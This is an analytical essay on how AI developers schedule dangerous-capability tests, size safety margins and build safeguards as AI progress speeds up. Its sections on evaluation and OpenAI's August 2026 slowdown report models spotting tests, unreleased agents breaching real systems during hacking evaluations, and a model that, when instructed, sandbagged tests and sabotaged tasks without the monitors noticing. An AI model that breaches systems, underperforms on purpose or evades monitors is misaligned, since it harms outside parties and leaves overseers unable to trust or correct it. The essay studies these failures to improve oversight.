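Biology will probably provide the next test of whether AI research ability gives early warning of other dangers. Anthropic's upper biological threshold covers models that can replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. Anthropic had not declared that threshold met when it declared its AI research threshold met, so this time the research warning could come first.

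Anthropic's tests don't make clear how far away that threshold is. Expert teams had up to 16 hours to work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same results, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold, but he isn't convinced that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

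The pace of AI research is also worth watching, even though it doesn't show when other dangers will arrive. If the pace has doubled, the part of the remaining wait that depends on better models is about half as long, and the latest test results go out of date twice as quickly.

Whether the AI research threshold was reached first also depends on how the upper biological threshold is worded. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons. In May Anthropic changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may already help such people significantly but don't meet the new definition. Under the old wording, the company might well have had to declare by August that its models had reached the upper biological threshold, three months before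 it did so for AI research.

Even under the new wording, the research alarm will be useful only if it comes long enough before the other dangers. If Anthropic's models reach the upper biological threshold before the summer of 2027, a laboratory trial that takes as long as Active Site's would finish too late, even if it had started on the day of the November declaration.

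## How often to test models, and with what safety margin, when progress speeds up

Dangerous-capability tests measure the models a company has on the day it runs them, but the company relies on the results until the next round, while it keeps building better models. The safety margin has to cover that progress, plus whatever the tests missed. If AI research speeds up, a company that wants the same protection has to test more often or keep a wider margin.

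### What the margin has to cover

If a company tests its models every six months, its effective compute will triple between tests at Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year. At double that pace, or 81-fold a year, it will grow ninefold. If the safety margin is smaller than this growth, a model could cross a danger threshold before the next test.

The tests can also be wrong, and the most worrying error is missing an ability the model has. Testers try to avoid this through elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, extra training and computing power that get the best work from a model. But an attacker may try harder than the testers did, and somebody may discover a better technique a month later. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. When AISI allowed more computation on its cyber tasks, the best time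 horizon grew sevenfold. At the rate of improvement AISI had measured, that is about 13 months of progress, or more than two six-month test intervals.

Models may also notice when they are being tested. In a November entry in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, researchers describe using AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models had become better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This doesn't show that models deliberately do badly on capability tests, but a model that meant to could use the same skill. Tests can also overstate what models can do. METR looked at code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a well-known benchmark and found that about half of those that passed its automatic checks would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

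Because effective compute compounds, the two parts of the margin multiply. Suppose the testers may have missed as much ability as a doubling of effective compute would add. If effective compute triples in six months at the baseline pace, a six-month interval needs a margin of 3 × 2 = 6 times. At double the pace, it grows ninefold, and the margin must be 9 × 2 = 18 times. To keep its sixfold margin at that pace, the company has to test every three months.

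A wider margin sets off the alarm for models that are further from being dangerous. At the baseline pace, an 18-fold margin would set it off almost 16 months before models reach the threshold. The company might spend that time paying for safeguards and turning away legitimate users because of a model that can't yet do serious harm.

Safety margins are also hard to measure. A test gives a score, such as the share of questions a model gets right. To show that the model has a sixfold margin, the company has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would score, which is possible only if abilities improve fairly smoothly. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, and seven months of baseline progress is a 3.6-fold gain in effective compute. One surprise of that size would use up most of a sixfold margin.

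### Anthropic's rules since 2023

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to run full tests every three months and keep a sixfold safety margin, which it called a "buffer". Effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in three months at the baseline pace, so the buffer left room for testers to miss a further 3.5-fold gain. At double that pace, it would still have covered three months of progress and a missed twofold gain.

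The company could not fully follow these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, after using the extra time to improve its elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no technique for making a confident prediction. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

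Anthropic then relaxed both rules. It now required a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to trained models. Instead of a buffer, it required testers to match the effort adversaries would make and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results.

Anthropic argued for the longer interval on the grounds that rushed testers do worse work. Whether that makes a longer interval safer depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that rushed tests every three months miss a threefold gain in effective compute, while thorough tests every six months miss only a 1.5-fold gain. The table shows the safety margin the company would need.

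| Pace of progress | Rushed tests every three months | Thorough tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.2× | 4.5× |
| Double | 9× | 13.5× |

On these figures, the longer interval is safer until progress reaches about 1.3 times the baseline pace, after which the shorter one is safer, including at double the pace. The error sizes are invented, but for any such pair, frequent, rougher tests give better protection once progress is fast enough. Anthropic's 2024 argument was reasonable, but it is weaker if the company's pace of progress has since roughly doubled, as METR estimates.

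The fourfold trigger partly corrects for this, because faster progress reaches it sooner. At the baseline pace, effective compute takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold, so the six-month rule would apply first. At double the pace, the trigger would apply first, after 3.8 months.

But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's initial training. It had no good measure of what fine-tuning, better prompting and better tools added afterwards, so it counted those improvements in calendar time. If a speed-up came mostly from them, the company could still wait six months between full tests while twice as much improvement accumulated. This was already a realistic possibility. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning were unlocking new capabilities with less training than before.

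Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now sets deadlines for reports instead of tests. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For models in internal use, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. The policy gives no figure for the safety margin. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

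Just before a new Risk Report appears, the previous one could describe models from seven months earlier. Effective compute would have grown 3.6-fold in that time at the baseline pace and 13-fold at double the pace. The 30-day updates narrow the gap for some internal models, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff begin to use the model. The updates also leave out biological and chemical weapons. If an unreleased model improved sharply only at work on these weapons, Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis until it released the model. That is defensible as long as nobody outside the company can get access to the model.

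### OpenAI, Google and the law

OpenAI ties its tests to deployments. Under its 2025 framework, it tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends what its models can do, even if only its own staff will use the agent. It retests an older model if the company changes how people can use the model, for instance by releasing the weights. If its forecasts suggest a model could be dangerous before release, it tests a checkpoint during development.

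OpenAI's testing therefore speeds up whenever its releases do, but the company has set no limit on how much progress can occur between rounds of tests, and no numerical safety margin. These rules may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

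OpenAI has a second framework for legal compliance, which covers the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). For the European code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It skips the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to think the risk has changed, but this wording does not require it to.

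Anthropic's current policy also sets six months as the longest interval, which allows ninefold growth at double the pace. OpenAI can act sooner, because it also promises an update whenever it has reason to think its earlier judgment no longer holds. But someone has to notice that reason, most likely through the lighter tests.

Under California law, OpenAI publishes its assessment results in transparency reports. It reviews the whole framework at least once every 12 months, during which effective compute would grow 81-fold at double the baseline pace. OpenAI mentions no separate testing interval for the California law.

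OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" without putting a number on them. As an example, it cites its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. This makes the margin depend on how good the tests are. A company with weak tests can rule out very little and has to act early, but it can safely wait longer as its tests improve. The danger is that a test wrongly rules something out, perhaps because the testers failed to elicit the model's full abilities.

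Google DeepMind keeps alert thresholds below its danger thresholds and reserves the option to move them. It has also recently defined weaker versions of the dangerous capabilities themselves. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes these "tracked" tiers for weapons and for misalignment. In October the company assessed Gemini 4 Argon for weapons risks at both the tracked and the full level (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

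Testing for a lower tier, an easier ability that should come first, provides a safety margin that testers don't have to express in effective compute. Anthropic used this approach in 2025, when it considered both of its AI research thresholds safely distant as long as its models could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once models pass a lower tier, it stops being informative, and the company would have to test for the full threshold, which is much harder. METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models had passed Anthropic's lower tier by early 2026.

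### Letting progress set the interval

A company could test after a fixed amount of progress instead of on fixed dates. The table compares testing every six months with testing after each fourfold increase. The last column accounts for the time testing takes, which Anthropic wanted to finish within about a month of each increase.

| Pace of progress | Growth in a fixed six months | Fourfold trigger falls due every | Growth by the time the triggered tests finish |
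|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 7.6 months | 4.8× |
| Double | 9× | 3.8 months | 5.8× |
| Three times | 27× | 2.5 months | 6.9× |
| Five times | 243× | 1.5 months | 10× |

The trigger limits the damage from faster progress far better than a fixed six-month interval does. At double the pace, the trigger would still barely protect a company with only a sixfold margin, leaving almost no room for test error, while the six-month interval would not protect it at all.

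The drawback is that full tests become more frequent. At double the pace of progress, staff start a new round about every four months and spend a quarter of their time testing. At five times the pace, they spend two-thirds of their time testing, and the rushed work that Anthropic complained about in 2024 would return. Hiring more testers would help with some tests, but few people are qualified to judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon.

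The trigger also needs a measure of progress that suits every danger. Anthropic proposed a weighted average of data from areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. With such an average, a burst of progress in coding could trigger a full round of biological tests that finds nothing new. Worse, a jump in biological ability might barely change the average. A company could avoid this by giving each danger its own trigger, but each trigger would need its own measure of progress, and nobody has one for biology that captures laboratory work.

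### Quick checks between full tests

Most of the cost of frequent testing comes from the full rounds, so companies use cheaper tests to decide when to run one. In 2025 Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment that compared each new model with the last one to have gone through a full round. Comparing it with the most recent model would have been a mistake, because small gains can add up without prompting a full test. If four successive models were each 1.5 times ahead of the one before, none might seem to need a full test, but the fourth would be about five times ahead of the last fully tested model.

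OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a danger threshold. If a model scores below them, OpenAI's safety advisers can conclude that nothing more is needed. If they need more evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts, people trying to misuse the model, or laboratory studies. OpenAI also uses deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure what they should.

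Automated checks are quick enough to run on every model, but they measure proxies. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but cannot establish that it has. Even ruling it out depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities, so a low score after little effort is very weak evidence. Models also already score near the maximum on many of the tests that are easiest to automate, so scores on those tests will not show further progress.

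Relying on quick checks is more dangerous when progress is fast and in-depth tests are rare. If a quick check stops tracking real ability in March and the next in-depth test is in September, the company relies on a bad test for six months. At double the usual pace, models make a year's worth of ordinary progress in that time. A company that relies on quick checks should therefore also schedule its in-depth tests by progress.

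### Testing before a model is finished

When a company tests a model just before release, it learns about dangers its own staff may already have been exposed to for months. Testing earlier would help, especially for autonomy and AI research capabilities, which could cause harm through internal use.

Anthropic's 2025 policy covered tests during training only when one of its models required stronger security than the company could yet provide. Anthropic would then monitor any model still in pretraining. If that model became as capable as the first, Anthropic would pause its training until the security was ready. It would compare the two models by effective compute, which staff can estimate during training.

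Estimating biological or cyber ability during initial training is harder. A half-trained model may not follow instructions or use tools reliably, so testers have to give it some extra training to see what it could do. Anthropic required at least this much for its full tests. Repeating the work at every checkpoint would take a lot of effort, and the estimates could still be far too low, because much of a modern model's skill comes from later training. These early tests can give warning of danger, but they are poor evidence that a model is safe.

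In August 2026, OpenAI moved its checks earlier after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, while it did smaller runs and tested the resulting models. Small runs cost less and come before the dangerous model exists, but they are useful only if the large model behaves like a scaled-up version of the small one.

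Companies are also adding checks when staff start to use a model. Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment. It also lists, as a limitation of its misalignment assessment, that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour at that stage. These checks cover models that a release-based rule would miss, but they delay the company's own research, since its staff want the new model as soon as it exists.

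Testing can itself be hazardous. Axios reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. More tests of hacking ability create more chances for this to happen unless the company isolates the tests properly, which takes time. When OpenAI tightened its requirements, it had to pause many jobs involving its Astra model until it could move them to more secure systems. It gave safety work priority in the move, but only some of the model's evaluations could go ahead immediately. OpenAI also began monitoring all training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. So as models become more dangerous, the company needs to test more often, but each test takes more preparation and compute.

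### Forecasts and automated testers

A company can also try to predict its next test results. In every full round, Anthropic's testers had to forecast how much better people would become at drawing out a model's abilities and how a model would score on the same tasks when the next round began. If the forecast came close to a threshold, the company could test sooner or allow less progress before the next test. The officer overseeing the policy could reduce the fourfold allowance for a model just below a threshold until stronger safeguards were in place. If the allowance were cut to twofold, for example, the next round would come after 3.8 months at the baseline pace and 1.9 months at double the pace.

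Forecasting takes very little effort, but Anthropic called its own forecasts informal and hoped to make them reliable enough for risk judgments later. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress recently. Someone who extrapolates last year's trend would predict threefold growth over the next six months. If the pace has doubled, growth would actually be ninefold, three times the forecast. A forecast is therefore a good reason to test earlier but a weak reason to delay a test.

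Automation could shorten the tests. If AI progress doubled in speed, a company that cut its testing time from a month to two weeks would lose no more of its safety margin to testing than before. Anthropic already has some evidence that AI can take over one kind of testing. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method that could match all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways around its weapons filters. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early.

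That system tests safeguards rather than dangerous abilities. It can detect its own successes, because a forbidden answer gets past the filter, but an automated tester has no similar way to detect whether a laboratory plan would work for a beginner. Automated testing will probably help most with cyber and software tasks, which are already the easiest to measure, and least with biology. Companies would also be relying on AI systems to judge other AI systems, often ones they had trained in similar ways, despite the risk of tampering that Anthropic warns about. People would still need to repeat a sample of the automated tests by hand.

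### When a full test takes too long

Some tests take too long to keep up with progress, however the company schedules them. About eight months passed between the start of the Active Site trial and its publication. If progress doubled its pace, the fourfold trigger would require new tests twice in that time. Such a trial would still show what beginners could do with an old model, but the company would have to decide about the new one without comparable results.

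In that position a company can act on the quick test and finish the full one later, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, after more tests. Effective compute would have grown by only about a third in those 25 days, even at double the baseline pace.

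Astra's first alarm turned out to be right, so OpenAI would have had to pay for the precautions anyway. Biology would be a harder case. If a quick written test raised an alarm that only a laboratory trial could settle, the company might have to keep expensive safeguards on a harmless model for eight months. By the time the company learned that the model was harmless, it would probably have replaced that model with one untested in a laboratory.

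## Whether stronger safeguards can be ready in time

An early warning protects people only if the safeguards are in place before the dangerous model can do harm. This depends on how long it takes to reach the next capability level and how long it takes to build the safeguards that level needs. Faster AI research shortens the time between levels, but it shortens the time needed to build safeguards only where AI can do the building.

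### How the clocks compare

OpenAI's cyber thresholds give the best-dated example of how quickly models can move from one capability level to the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and suspected six months later, in August, that Astra was Critical. Its models had already improved from 27 per cent on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The gap has been longer in biology. Anthropic added its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and 18 months later it had still not declared that its models had reached the upper biological threshold.

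Companies rarely publish how long a safeguard takes to build, but dates in their announcements give a rough idea. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its teams were already building the misuse protections for its next safeguard level. These included access controls, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, so building them took at least seven months.

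Public defences also take time to put in place. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch other flaws, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The table compares these times with the growth in effective compute on Anthropic's illustrative baseline.

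| Safeguard | Time taken | Growth at the baseline pace | Growth at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's extra protections, from first suspicion to release | 27 days | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Median patch for a flaw attackers already exploit | 87 days | 1.7× | 2.9× |
| Median patch for other flaws | 107 days | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Anthropic's biological misuse protections | At least 7 months | 3.6× | 13× |

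Suppose a company keeps a sixfold safety margin and starts building safeguards, which take seven months, on the day its models enter that margin. At the baseline pace of AI progress, the margin lasts almost ten months, so the safeguards are ready in time. At double the pace, it lasts less than five months, and the dangerous model arrives before the safeguards are finished. To have them ready, the company would have to start at least two months before its models enter the margin.

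### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The Astra case seems to show that a company can finish safeguards in under a month, but OpenAI had to slow its own research to do it and already had something to build on.

The slowdown began after AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym breached Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each kind of job before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training, while it tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

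Astra was not involved in the breach. But once OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be Critical, internal work on it had to meet new security requirements or stop. These included strict isolation from the internet and other internal networks, so that breaking out of one system would not be enough to reach the others. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

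By 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run but still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying subscribers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

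OpenAI could do this in 27 days partly because it had been improving its cyber safeguards with every release since February, and because much of the remaining work was software. It moved jobs into isolated environments, trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and added monitoring. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection had to catch the rest.

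The monitoring uses computing power for as long as the models run. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, or one extra computer for every five. With a fixed supply of chips, the company would therefore get about 17 per cent less work from its models. Better monitoring software might reduce that loss, but a company that relies on more AI researchers will have more activity to monitor.

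People still have to respond to alerts. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model could do considerable damage in that hour if it works much faster than a person. The version of the monitoring that OpenAI built for Astra's public release can stop suspicious actions automatically.

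OpenAI's safeguards were not ready when it first needed them. It had published its first framework in December 2023 and had treated its models as High in cybersecurity for six months, but many of its research jobs still lacked the security it wanted for a model that might be Critical. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. A breach, rather than a model reaching a capability threshold, exposed these gaps. But OpenAI then gave up research time to let its safeguards catch up.

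How well the safeguards caught up is less clear, because OpenAI judged them sufficient itself and one of them, monitoring, became less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results show that a safeguard can become less effective on the next model even while its developer expands it. They don't show that Astra would evade monitors by choice, and OpenAI found that it respected security limits much more reliably than Sol.

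### Building before the alarm

Anthropic's experience in May 2025 looks much smoother. It had already worked on misuse protections for months when it became unsure about Claude Opus 4's biological abilities, so it could activate stronger safeguards as a precaution while it continued to study the model. OpenAI prepared for biology in a similar way. In June 2025, it described the protections it was strengthening, and the next month it treated a model as High.

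The difference between the two cases therefore probably depends as much on the type of danger as on the company. A developer can add filters that block requests for weapons advice after a model is finished. A model that can hack out of a test environment is dangerous while it is still being trained, so the developer has to rebuild the systems its own researchers use every day.

Anthropic also made its security target easier in the month it activated the safeguards, by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. It reasoned that large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. That argument is reasonable for biology, but it means Anthropic was ready partly because it decided some protection could wait.

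Anthropic had a head start partly because its early policy listed the controls that future models would need. Since then it has gradually stopped specifying them in advance:

- In October 2024 it replaced many of the detailed requirements with outcomes that the safeguards had to achieve.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.
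- In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument a developer should make that the risk is low.

Anthropic had good reasons for these changes. Models don't reach capability thresholds in neat groups, and new research makes detailed methods obsolete. A list written in 2023 would probably not have included OpenAI's system of detectors and automated investigators. A flexible target may well produce better safeguards in the case of filters and monitoring, which a company can build in months.

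Requiring a strong argument instead of listing specific controls works less well for safeguards that take a long time to build. An engineer can order equipment and plan a secure building from a list of controls, but not from a requirement to make a strong argument. If a company waits until a threshold is close to work out what the argument requires, it loses months it could have spent on the slowest work. A sensible compromise would be to specify the safeguards that take longest to build years ahead and leave the quicker ones open.

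Anthropic considers the pressure to meet goals in time one of the successes of its earlier policy, which is also an argument for setting some goals well before a model needs them. The company has kept some of that pressure through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades its own progress. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

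### Protecting model weights from states

Security against governments is probably the protection that most needs advance planning. On RAND's five-level security scale, level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking groups, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. Anthropic expects that a developer will probably need security at roughly level 4 for models at either the upper biological threshold or the AI research threshold.

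Anthropic's policy gives no build time for level 4. By April 2026 the company had launched "moonshot" projects, which research ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. Seven months later it declared that it had met the AI research threshold, so at least part of the work on matching security was still exploratory when the capability arrived. Anthropic did not break its policy, because it recommends level 4 for the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone. But if such a model does need level 4, Anthropic's security was behind its capabilities.

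Software alone can't close this gap. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for its lower security standard included automated software scanning and central analysis of activity logs, both of which AI could help build. They also included buying computers directly from vetted manufacturers, sweeping offices for surveillance equipment, training staff to report insider threats, and assembling an in-house security team. An AI system could write the equipment list and the training course in minutes, but suppliers would still have to deliver the equipment and managers would have to find people they trusted.

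### The argument that AI speeds up defence

OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", and thinks this will let monitoring, alignment and security grow along with capability. If a new model is twice as good at breaking into systems, OpenAI can have it attack the company's own defences and repair the weak points before anyone else gets a similar model. OpenAI is already investing in automated tests that do this continuously.

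Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Models are now useful for finding flaws, but somebody still has to confirm that each flaw is real and write and test a repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the new version.

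Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected organisations and open-source developers access to the company's strongest hacking models for defensive work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Of these, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers awaiting repair, and Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed.

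The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on its disclosure dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the larger number includes flaws that maintainers have repaired without replying to Anthropic's report. It is a better measure of how well defenders are doing, because a repaired flaw is safe whether or not anyone updated its status. Openwall (2026), a security site, copied the dashboard's figures in May, which makes it possible to see the trend.

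| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers repaired flaws faster than the ledger suggests, and the share they had repaired doubled. But Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for every one that maintainers patched, so the number left open tripled. Part of that backlog exists only because some reports are recent and maintainers need time to deal with them. Still, AI sped up finding flaws much more than it sped up the whole process of repairing them.

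Most findings never reached a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and outside security firms had checked only about 6,400 findings, or 17 per cent of the total. In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. By then Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk.

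This moves the work of checking to people who may have even less time for it. The maintainers of curl, widely used software in which Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw, got 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 they had published by early November, 19 described no real vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its description of *OSS Scanner* (2026) that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle. Cornelißen adds that in one analysis Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent, which makes it harder for maintainers to see what to fix first.

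VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in showing that a rival source of findings is poor. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, which leaves out an important success for defenders. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Anthropic's models on their own code and repair it without telling the public how each flaw was found. Poireault reports that Microsoft set a record for security fixes in three consecutive monthly updates. Companies whose paid engineers control their own code seem able to repair far more flaws than volunteers can.

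The danger from the backlog may also be smaller than its size suggests. VulnCheck linked 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Many of the rest may be hard to exploit or affect few people. But attackers choose flaws partly by how much effort they take to exploit, and Astra-like models reduce that effort.

Better AI could also relieve the shortage of reviewers. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks each finding and produces a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of its 120 findings. Models get quick feedback when writing such demonstrations, so AI may soon do much of the checking that now limits Glasswing. The delay would then come from maintainers having to decide whether a repair might break something else.

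### From a repair to a safe computer

A repaired flaw is still dangerous until people install the update, and attackers usually move first. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), while Moody's figure for the typical patch is 87 days. The two studies cover different flaws, so the comparison is only approximate, and Moody's used data from February 2026, before the most capable hacking models appeared.

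Automatic updates are the obvious remedy, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends them wherever an organisation can accept the risk that an update causes an outage. It describes the delay from manual approval as the main risk now. Most operating systems and cloud services already offer automatic updates, so a more capable AI would add little. A hospital that can't let its machines restart during an operation needs spare equipment or a safe time to update.

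Limiting who can use a model gives defenders some time, but not necessarily enough. Moody's cites an AISI estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months before. If that gap held for Astra, models with comparable abilities would be freely available between January and April 2027. At the patching speeds Moody's measured, a flaw found in the month before then would still be open on more than half of the affected systems. If AI progress became twice as fast for everyone, the gap would probably shrink further, while hospitals would still patch at the same speed.

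### The work that AI can't shorten

In the running example, the defenders have to finish in month 21 instead of month 30 to leave people exposed to the pathogen for no longer than before. The table shows how many of their 30 months would have to be work that AI can speed up.

| How much faster AI does the work it can help with | Months of such work needed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 2× | 18 |
| 4× | 12 |
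| 10× | 10 |
| Instantly | 9 |

If AI can help with fewer than nine months of the work, no improvement in AI will get the safeguards ready in time. The other 21 months or more would still be spent on work such as building, hiring, testing on people and passing laws. Defenders could then keep up only by starting earlier, doing several jobs at once, or getting the company to hold its model back.

AI can probably speed up work on misuse filters more than on any other safeguard, since Anthropic has already automated the search for ways around its own filters. Monitoring is also mostly software, but it needs chips. Security against states needs software, equipment and trusted people, and it won't be ready until the slowest of these is.

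Biosecurity probably has the largest share of slow work. AI may help design a treatment, but people still have to take it through the years of clinical trials that Narayanan described. This work can go much faster in an emergency. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was possible because governments and manufacturers ran stages of the work in parallel, paid for factories before the trials had finished, and could draw on years of earlier vaccine research.

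Anthropic's plan for the upper biological threshold includes identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommending ways for governments to detect and respond to them early. Anthropic can write those recommendations quickly, but officials would then have to find money, buy detection equipment, and agree on who may see the results.

Passing and enforcing laws also takes time. Anthropic thinks the best way to make the whole industry safe is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must justify their models' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. It hopes countries will agree on standards so that developers can't gain by moving to the most lenient one. Lawyers could use AI to draft such rules quickly, but legislatures would still need to debate them, and regulators would need staff able to judge developers' arguments. Voluntary reviews by independent bodies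 could start sooner, but developers could decline to take part.

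## What crossing an AI research threshold should set off

Anthropic had begun much of its planned response to the AI research threshold before it announced, in November 2026, that it had met the threshold, so crossing it required little new action. OpenAI's decision that month to rate a model High for self-improvement also had modest consequences. If automated research does bring other dangers closer, the companies could do much more when they cross such thresholds.

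### What the frameworks require now

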